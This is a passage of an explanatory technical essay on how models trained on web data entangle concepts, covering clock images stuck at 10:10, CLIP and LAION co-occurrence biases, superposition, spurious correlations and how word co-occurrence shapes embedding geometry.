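# Unwanted Concept Entanglement in Models Trained on Web Data

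## How models turn web data into representations of concepts

Two concepts are entangled in a machine-learning model if activating, changing or removing one inside the model also changes the other. A concept is any property that a person can name and check in an input or output, such as "horse", "female" or "chest tube present". Concepts co-occur when they appear in the same caption, passage or image, and models trained on web pages and captioned pictures learn many of these pairings. Much entanglement is useful, because a model needs links between concepts to recognise something like a kitchen. Entanglement is unwanted when it makes the model wrong or unreliable for a stated use, so the same link can help in one use and cause errors in another.

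Image generators often draw analog clocks at ten past ten, even when the prompt asks for another time. In October 2026, Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical analog clocks without specifying a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the 276 images. When the prompt specified 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of images, and a quarter of the dials still showed 10:10. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time, while Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro put every dial at 10:10 whatever the prompt. In a few images from an earlier pilot, the requested time appeared as printed digits, for instance in the date window, while the hands pointed to 10:10. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*,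 varied the requested time and still found the hands at 10:10 on 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Gemini Nano Banana.

Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) report in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* that watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s, whereas the usual time in the 1920s and 1930s was 8:20. Their 46 participants found watches set at 10:10 more pleasant than the same watches at 11:30 or 8:20, perhaps because the hands resemble a smile. Image generators probably learned to show 10:10 from such photographs, though Cazzaniga's design does not test this. Güzelant and colleagues offer limited evidence for it. They retrained a generator on 10,406 clock pictures in which 10:10 was rarer than the average time, and it then placed both hands within 6° of the requested time in 63–78% of images, against under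 1% for unmodified models. But they also gave the model the hand angles as numbers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the balanced pictures alone.

### Embeddings and activations

A neural network works only on numbers, so it turns a word, a text or an image into a list of them, called an embedding, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

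Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how one compares them. Treat each list as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add), and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0 because the arrows are at right angles. Doubling an arrow's length doesn't change the similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A high value shows only that the model treats two things alike, not why it does.

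### What training rewards

A language model learns by predicting the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). It uses its last activations to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. For example, if the text is "she fed the horse some hay", the penalty for the last word is 1.39 if the model gave "hay" a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave it 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to lower this penalty over billions of passages. The model can learn to use any earlier word that improves its predictions, whether that word is relevant to the meaning or just tends to appear nearby.

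CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, learns to match pictures with captions. One encoder embeds the image and another embeds the text. From a batch of N pairs come N² possible combinations, and training raises the similarity of the N real ones and lowers that of the rest. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, set out the penalty, which for one image i is

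−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and T is a "temperature" that sets how sharply differences count. The full loss adds the same term with images and captions exchanged. Take a photograph of a horse in a meadow, with similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to a caption about a sofa, and T = 0.1. The right caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73, and the penalty is 0.31. Raising the right similarity to 0.40 cuts the penalty to 0.13.

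The model encodes the caption as one embedding and the image as another, and no label ties the word "horse" to the animal's pixels. If the horse is standing on grass, detecting the grass can be enough to match the photo to its caption rather than to one about a sofa. Training therefore associates every word in the caption with everything visible in the image. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, a 2025 paper on CLIP, links the resulting bias to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two concepts co-occur and how often they would by chance.

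*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) tested which colour word CLIP matched to the lemon in pictures containing a lemon and an eggplant. CLIP tended to choose "purple", because the word "lemon" already matched the lemon and "purple" matched the eggplant, which the text didn't mention. According to the paper, CLIP treats the image and caption as two "bags of concepts", with little record of which attribute belongs to which object.

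The same matching lets CLIP classify a picture without further training. It embeds captions such as "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a sofa" and picks the one closest to the picture. The background can strongly affect the result. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that one CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. They had chosen the backgrounds by looking for drops in that model's accuracy, so the test was deliberately hard.

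Text-to-image diffusion models run on a different task. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the spoiled picture and an encoding of its caption. Güzelant and colleagues write the error as

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise added, z_t the noisy picture (in a compressed form), t the noise level, c the encoded text and ε_θ the network's prediction. If the true noise at one point is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.3, that point contributes 0.04. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, often 28 or 50 of them.

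Co-occurrence in the training data affects an image most easily in the early denoising steps. When noise hides nearly everything, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over the training pictures that fit the caption. If most pictures captioned "watch" show 10:10, the average leans towards 10:10 before any hands are visible. The same thing can happen with a cup. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), a request for iced coke in a tea cup produced iced coke in a glass.

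Newer generators have the same overall design but use different components. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a text encoder joined to a diffusion transformer and trained by flow matching, in which the network learns to move from noise towards an image. Commercial services also expand the user's prompt first. A word in the prompt can still affect the image when the prompt doesn't call for the thing it names to be shown. When asked for a coach "as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Huang and colleagues found such intrusions in 41% to 73% of images across eight systems, but they had selected most of the prompts because a generator had already failed on them.

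### Directions, probes and correlation

Many methods for finding or removing a concept assume that it varies along a line in embedding or activation space, called a concept direction. A toy example shows how to find such a direction and how co-occurrence with other concepts can skew it.

In a hypothetical set of ten photographs, four show a horse on grass, four show neither a horse nor grass, one shows a horse on sand, and one shows grass without a horse. An idealised network gives each photograph two activations. The first is 1 if there is a horse and 0 if not, and the second encodes grass in the same way.

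Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Of ten photographs, five show a horse, five show grass, and four show both, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Covariance depends on the units of the two quantities. Correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (here 0.5 each), which gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

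The simplest way to find a "horse" direction is to subtract the average activations of the photographs without a horse, (0, 0.2), from the average of those with one, (1, 0.8). The result, (1, 0.6), points partly towards grass. If we score photographs by their dot product with this direction, the horse on sand scores 1 and the empty meadow still scores 0.6. This network represents horse and grass with separate activations, so the grass component comes entirely from the choice of photographs. The covariances of the two activations with the label "horse" are 0.25 and 0.15, which give the same direction at a quarter of the length. With more activations, the covariances between all pairs form a table called the covariance matrix.

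A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the concept as present if the total is positive. Weights of (1, 0) with a constant of −0.5 give the horse on sand a total of 0.5 and the meadow −0.5, and sort all ten photographs correctly. Weights of (0, 1) use only the grass activation but still sort eight of the ten correctly, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show which concept it detects.

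A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trained probes on a language model that takes images as input. The probes detected whether an object was in the picture with 94.92% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 80.79% accurate. The paper attributes much of the error to the last layer, which turns activations into words. Among objects missing from a picture, that layer gave higher scores to ones, such as "TV" and "laptop", that usually appear with the objects present.

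### What the web puts into the data

OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, so most replications have used the open collections of LAION, a German-founded non-profit, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Developers of current commercial generators have grown reluctant to disclose their data, so LAION is at best a substitute for it, but it remains the web-scale collection that outsiders have examined most closely.

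Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description that a page supplies for screen readers and search engines. They used the alt-text as captions. They dropped texts under five characters, image files under 5 KB and duplicates, then embedded each image and its text with CLIP and discarded pairs whose cosine similarity fell below 0.3, a threshold they picked by looking at examples. For the larger *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used thresholds of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion.

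Each step introduces regularities that nobody chose. Alt-text is short and often written to improve a shop's search ranking. A seller who writes "men's steel watch" has no reason to mention the hands. *DOS* (2025) reports that more than 63% of LAION-400M captions contain fewer than three noun phrases, so much of what a picture shows goes unnamed, and a model can associate it with the few words present. Duplicates also give some pictures more weight than others. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

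The filter was meant to keep images that matched their captions, but it also favoured images that contained caption text. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) found printed words in 54.6% of the images in LAION's two-billion-pair English set, and the captions frequently repeated those words. Images with printed text had an average CLIP similarity of 0.336. Painting over the text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed patches of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selected subsets of the data. Models trained on captions that repeat printed text became good at spotting words but lost most of their ability to recognise other content. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect on the models.

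Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, were trained on images that LAION had also filtered for beauty. LAION scored the images with a linear estimator on CLIP embeddings, in effect a "beautiful" direction, learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the filter in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and found that images with captions mentioning women passed the strict threshold more often than chance would predict, while those with captions mentioning men passed less often. In the set selected with a laxer threshold, 25 web domains, mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, supplied about 36% of the images.

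In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million detected people, then counted which words appeared with them. A linear fit to these co-occurrences predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION-400M. This fit doesn't prove that changing the counts would have changed the models, but it is a reason to check simple co-occurrence first when looking for the source of such bias.

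## What makes an association between concepts unwanted

When researchers call two concepts "entangled", they may mean that the concepts co-occur in the training data, that their representations inside the model overlap, that the model's output depends on one concept when it should depend on the other, or that changing one concept inside the model also changes the other. Only the last is entanglement in the strict sense. Each of these can be true while the next is false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

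### Four meanings of entanglement

Concepts can co-occur in the data without overlapping inside the model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data in which some features always appeared together. (A feature is a property that a network represents, whether or not a person could name it.) One network had to store two groups of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions. It placed the features within each group almost at right angles, so the overlap was between features from different groups. Overlap does less damage between features that are seldom active at the same time. When the networks had too little room to keep co-occurring features nearly at right angles, they put them side by side or merged them into one.

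If two concepts always appear together in the training data, we can't tell from that data which one a model has learned. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are male and no other men appear. One of its neurons makes the model choose the Spanish masculine "el". The neuron may detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Distinguishing the two requires sentences that break the pattern.

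Representations can also overlap without causing a wrong answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but "John" is correct for both.

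An output can depend on the wrong concept even if the model represents the two concepts separately. Suppose the idealised network from the ten photographs, which has separate activations for horse and grass, has a last layer that adds the horse activation to 0.6 times the grass activation and answers "horse" if the total exceeds 0.5. An empty meadow scores 0.6, so the network answers "horse". Setting the grass activation to 0 corrects the answer and leaves the horse activation unchanged. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports a similar error in real image classifiers, which confidently predicted "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no bird. The error alone doesn't show whether feeder and bird share a representation.

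Finally, changing one concept can change another even when their representations look separate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They rewrote the activations of two small language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few active features out of many. Most features responded to a single concept, but when the researchers set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest value in the training sentences, other concepts changed too. With one common type of autoencoder on the smaller model, the effect on the intended concept averaged about 0.3 times the combined effect on all the others. Setting features this high may exaggerate the side effects. Co-occurrence in the autoencoder's training sentences does not explain them, since raising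 the correlation between two concepts from 0.1 to 0.9 improved the ratio in some cases and worsened it in others.

### Superposition, shortcuts and bias

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if they are rarely active together. Superposition can therefore make unrelated concepts overlap because both are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions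 that overlap less with others.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition may cause some of these neurons, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as distinct, since a network in superposition can also contain neurons with a single meaning. Deciding which features are unrelated can be hard. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when the features it responds to are independent in the data. Horses and saddles are not independent, so a neuron that responds to both may simply detect riding.

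Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the classic examples, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. The estimate depends on how one treats weak activations, which tend to involve associated concepts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that larger models need more neurons for each token, about twenty times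 as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. That makes a model harder to interpret but doesn't show that single neurons have several meanings. If Cammarata is right, concepts that share a neuron are usually related, and the harder problem is deciding which connections the model should have.

In shortcut learning, a model solves its task by relying on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a model that Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and the token's position differed between hospitals. Social bias concerns how a model treats or portrays groups of people. It can arise from entanglement, but a voice assistant may also fail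 on an accent simply because its training data included too few speakers with that accent. Entanglement can occur without social bias too, as when a model links horses with grass.

### Testing what counts as unwanted

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one in which neither variable causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% gave a causal reason for calling a correlation spurious. The other reasons were that the correlation did not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or was not what a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

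The most intuitive test is irrelevance to the task, which separates "waitress" from "nurse". A waitress is by definition a woman, so a model that links the word to "female" has learned its meaning, but a nurse can be of any gender. The test is harder to apply to a saddle and a horse. The saddle is not part of the horse, so it looks irrelevant if the task is to label the animal, but a caption for a riding lesson needs both. Bell and Wang describe a photograph labelled "tench" in which an angler holds up the fish. The angler is irrelevant only because the list of permitted labels has no word for one. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, which would not cover the saddle because saddles do predict horses.

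Horses and donkeys show another limit of this test. Their representations overlap because the animals look alike, and would overlap even if no photograph had ever shown both. Hooves and long faces are relevant to recognising either animal. The overlap helps a model recognise an unfamiliar breed, but it also makes it harder to remove horses from an image generator while keeping donkeys.

A more exact test is whether the association holds when the setting changes. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature X stable for a label Y if P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the feature, is the same in every setting. If 90% of the saddle pictures in a riding magazine show a horse, but only 5% of those in a saddler's online shop do, then the saddle is an unstable feature for the label "horse". The association between "waitress" and "female" holds in both places, but the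 one between "nurse" and "female" would also mostly hold, because most nurses are women.

Whether an association appears unwanted can depend on the settings in which it is tested. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A model that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung may appear reliable in ten hospitals if all ten test it on patients already under treatment. But it will miss new patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis. Bell and Wang point out that no association holds in every conceivable setting. Researchers therefore have to specify which settings matter, but they rarely do so.

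Another test is whether an association is stronger in the model than in its data. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, and a model has to guess a nurse's gender from the job alone. If it answers "female" in a random 80% of cases, it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If it always answers "female", it is right 80% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model to always answer "female", which exaggerates the association. The test detects this, but it treats the associations in the data as correct. The X-ray model would pass if it reproduced the link between tube and disease at exactly its original strength, yet it could still be useless for new patients. The test would also wrongly flag the association between horse and donkey, because the two seldom appear in the same caption but any competent model represents them similarly.

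Some associations are objectionable even when accurate. A generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every chief executive as a man follows a real pattern in employment but also reinforces a stereotype. Bell and Wang describe a similar problem in the detection of abusive posts. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so mentions of them predict it, but a filter that uses this association will also penalise people who innocently mention their own identity. However, an association is not necessarily objectionable because it involves a sensitive attribute. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models use gender to predict hair colour. Bell and Wang doubt that this does much harm to how anyone is portrayed.

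Whether an association is unwanted depends on what the model is for, so no single test works for all these cases. Users must decide which outputs would be wrong before they call an association unwanted. For example, if a picture library needs images of both male and female nurses, a generator that draws only women is wrong for that use, whatever proportion of nurses are women.

### Should a model drop every non-causal association?

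A simpler rule would be for developers to keep only the associations in which one thing causes the other and remove the rest. The argument for this rule is that people use models in settings unlike the training data, where an association due to coincidence or a shared cause may disappear but a causal relation will persist. A model trained for average accuracy uses any cue that helps, including those that will later fail.

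*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) supports the premise about persistence, stating that causal features tend to remain stable across settings. In a lung cancer example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model that used every feature did slightly better on a second study of the same kind as its training data, but a model limited to causal features did better on a randomised trial. The unrestricted model included a variable that distorted its estimate of smoking's effect.

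Yet some non-causal associations are very stable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one could predict the tide fairly well from the moonlight. Causal relations, meanwhile, can change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models using only causal features with models using all features on 16 prediction tasks, with tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The models using all features were more accurate on every task, in new settings as well as familiar ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal features in that study changed their relation to the outcome between settings, while some non-causal ones did not. On that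 reading, the study does not show that stable causes are poor predictors, but it still counts against the premise that causes can be trusted to be stable. Tables of survey and health data also differ greatly from web photographs, where a change of background can be more drastic.

It is difficult to use causality to decide which associations are unwanted. Disease leads doctors to insert a chest tube, so a rule that keeps causal associations would keep the one between the disease and the tube. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a stricter rule for clinical models, which is to predict an outcome from its causes and never from its consequences. This rule excludes the tube, but applied to photographs it would exclude nearly every feature, because even the mane and hooves in a picture of a horse are consequences of the horse being there.

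Dropping consequences also loses information. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting an outcome. This set contains the outcome's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. On 3,450 artificial tasks, giving models only this set typically reduced their error, by a median of 35% for one simple method and 2% for another that already ignored most useless features. But leaving out a needed feature increased error more than keeping a redundant one in every comparison. In a linear model with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, ten redundant features add about 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the squared error. More data shrinks this added error but does not remove the error from a missing feature. The tasks had the same causal structure in training and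 testing, so they measure the effect of lost information but not the danger of a changed setting.

Associations are most useful when the direct evidence is incomplete. For example, trees might hide so much of an animal that it could equally well be a horse or a cow. If saddles appear in 20% of horse pictures and 0.1% of cow pictures, seeing a saddle changes the odds of a horse from 1:1 to 200:1. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that features outside the object corrected a classifier's mistakes for some kinds of object and caused them for others, and it warns against removing such features completely.

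A model may even be able to keep an unstable association and check it in each new setting. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* demonstrates this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a model must sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every setting. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% in a new setting. A model that uses colour as before will be right 10% of the time, and one that uses only shape will be right 75% of the time. A model that adjusts for the reversal can reach 90%. It can do this without new labels, because colour will now agree with the guess from shape in 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of pictures, down from 70% in training. The method requires enough unlabelled pictures from the new setting, no connection between shape and colour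 except through the label, and a stable feature to start from, which an X-ray model that has learned only the tube does not have.

Even a good inference can be unwanted if the user expects an observation. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) discusses models that first predict concepts, such as the state of a knee joint, and then base a diagnosis on them. Some of these models still predicted a concept after researchers had masked the part of the image that showed it. Guessing from the surroundings is welcome when a horse is half hidden, but a doctor reading the model's output would mistake the same kind of guess for something visible on the scan.

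## How co-occurrence in text shapes the geometry of concepts

Language models learn both wanted and unwanted associations from how often words appear together. For the simplest models, researchers can now calculate from those counts where each word's embedding will end up. Some of the same arrangement also appears in larger models.

### Pointwise mutual information

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 captions, 20,000 contain "horse", 10,000 contain "saddle" and 6,000 contain both. If the words were unrelated, "horse" would appear in 2% of the saddle captions, as it does in 2% of all captions, which makes 200. The actual count is 30 times higher. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio:

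PMI(i, j) = ln [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

where Pᵢ is the share of captions containing word i and Pᵢⱼ the share containing both words. For "horse" and "saddle" it is ln [0.006 / (0.02 × 0.01)] = ln 30, or about 3.4. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0. Words that avoid each other have a negative PMI, which falls without limit as their joint count approaches zero.

A rare pairing can have a high PMI. If "farrier" appears in only three captions and all three mention a horse, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is 3.9, higher than for "saddle". PMI is also the same in both directions, even though 60% of the saddle captions mention a horse and only 30% of the horse captions mention a saddle. Its value depends on what counts as appearing together, which may mean sharing a caption, a window of a few words or several paragraphs.

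### From counts to embeddings

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single embedding that stays the same in every sentence. Training uses pairs of words that appear near each other in real text and pairs drawn at random. If s is the dot product of the two embeddings, the penalty is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a real pair and ln(1 + eˢ) for a random one, so training raises s for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

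Suppose training draws equal numbers of real and random pairs, and "horse" appears with "saddle" 30 times as often among the real pairs as among the random ones. Each real occurrence of this pair pushes s up with a force of 1/(1 + eˢ), and each random occurrence pushes it down with a force of eˢ/(1 + eˢ). The total forces balance when eˢ = 30, so the best value of s is ln 30, which is the PMI. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with discovering this link in 2014.

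No practical model can reach the best value for every pair. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, while embeddings of 200 numbers each provide only 2 million numbers to adjust. The model has to compromise, and the link to PMI does not say how. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out the compromise for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced each penalty curve with the parabola that matches it near s = 0. The best value for a pair then becomes

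M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

which is the excess over chance divided by the average of the actual and chance frequencies. If two words co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, M* is 0.40 and PMI 0.41. For "horse" and "saddle", M* is 2 × 29/31 = 1.87, well below the PMI of 3.4, because M* always stays between −2 and 2.

If training also gives less weight to very frequent pairs, the total penalty becomes the sum of squared differences between the embeddings' dot products and the table of M* values. The best solution with d numbers per word then keeps the d strongest components of that table (its leading eigenvectors). Each component has a score for every word and an overall strength, its eigenvalue. The table's entry for two words is the sum, over all components, of the product of their two scores and the component's strength.

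A toy table with four words shows what a model loses by keeping only a few components:

| M* | horse | saddle | sofa | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1.8 | 1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| saddle | 1.4 | 1.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| sofa | −1.6 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| lamp | −1.6 | −1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the strongest component, which has a strength of 6.4, "horse" and "saddle" have scores of 0.5, and "sofa" and "lamp" have scores of −0.5. Two weaker components, each with a strength of 0.4, separate "horse" from "saddle" and "sofa" from "lamp". A model with one number per word keeps only the strongest component and multiplies its scores by √6.4. "Horse" and "saddle" both get 1.26, and "sofa" and "lamp" both get −1.26, so the model's numbers distinguish stable words from living-room words but not "horse" from "saddle".

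A larger model has the same problem early in training, because it learns the strongest components first. Karkada and colleagues found that learning a component of strength λ takes time roughly equal to (1/λ) ln(λ/s₀²), where s₀² is the component's tiny initial size in the embeddings. If s₀² is 0.0001, the model takes about twelve times as long to separate "horse" from "saddle" as to separate the stable from the living room.

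The approximation works well. Karkada and colleagues used two billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 numbers each. The first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography, while much later ones had no clear meaning. Embeddings calculated directly from the M* table solved 66.3% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Embeddings calculated in the same way from the PMI table solved only 8.4%, because pairs that almost never co-occur have very large negative PMIs and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to fit them.

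### Analogies, circles and trees

In word embeddings, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this by assuming that words have attributes, such as feminine or royal, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. Suppose "she" appears near feminine words four times as often as near their masculine counterparts. Then the PMI with "she" rises by ln 4 = 1.39 from "man" to "woman", and by the same amount from "king" to "queen". If the two pairs also shift equally for every other neighbouring word, the step from "man" to "woman" in embedding space is identical to the step from "king" to "queen", and the model has a "female" direction although nobody labelled any word for gender. "Nurse" would also shift along that direction if it appeared mostly near feminine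 words.

Some concepts vary continuously, like the time of year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months co-occur on Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If every month moved forward by one, the table of co-occurrences would look about the same. The components of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair completes one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Historical years form an open curve because the last year does not lead back to the first. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that those years no longer follow the general pattern. The researchers found similar circles and curves inside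 Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters (adjustable weights).

Hierarchical categories give concepts a tree-like geometry. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words close together in WordNet, a database that files "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal", co-occur more often than distant ones. They proved that in an idealised tree the strong components separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. Word2vec embeddings and the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B both followed this order much more closely than expected by chance. A model with too few dimensions would therefore merge closely related concepts first.

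The most important result for unwanted associations is that words can have related embeddings even if they appear together no more often than chance. In their study of months, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level and recalculated the 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which is also a verb). Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" are also seasonal, so "December" and "January" appear near many of the same words. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

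The toy table behaves in the same way. If the horse–saddle entry is set to 0, meaning that the two words appear together only as often as chance predicts, both still appear less often than chance with "sofa" and "lamp". With one number per word, the dot product of "horse" and "saddle" therefore falls only from 1.6 to 1.14. With two numbers per word, it would fall to 0.24, so the association persists most in models with few dimensions for the size of their vocabulary. Filtering a dataset until "horse" and "saddle" appear together no more often than chance may therefore leave much of their association, because both words still appear with "rider" and "stable". The same effect may also explain why a model places "horse" near "donkey" when the two seldom share a caption.

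### When interference helps

Elhage and colleagues mostly treated the interference between features in superposition as noise for the network to minimise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that interference can be useful when features are correlated, as words in real text are.

The researchers divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. For each block, they recorded which of 10,000 frequent words (excluding words such as "the") appeared in it, as a list of ones and zeros that ignored order and repetition. They then trained a small network called an autoencoder to compress this list into a much shorter one, for example of 200 numbers, and rebuild the original from it. This set-up is useful because the researchers know exactly which features each input contains, which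 nobody knows for a large language model.

The network gives each word i a direction wᵢ in the short list and rebuilds the word's entry as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is in the block and 0 if not, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative total with 0. The first term is the signal from the word itself. The second is the interference, which adds a contribution from every other word in the block according to how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ.

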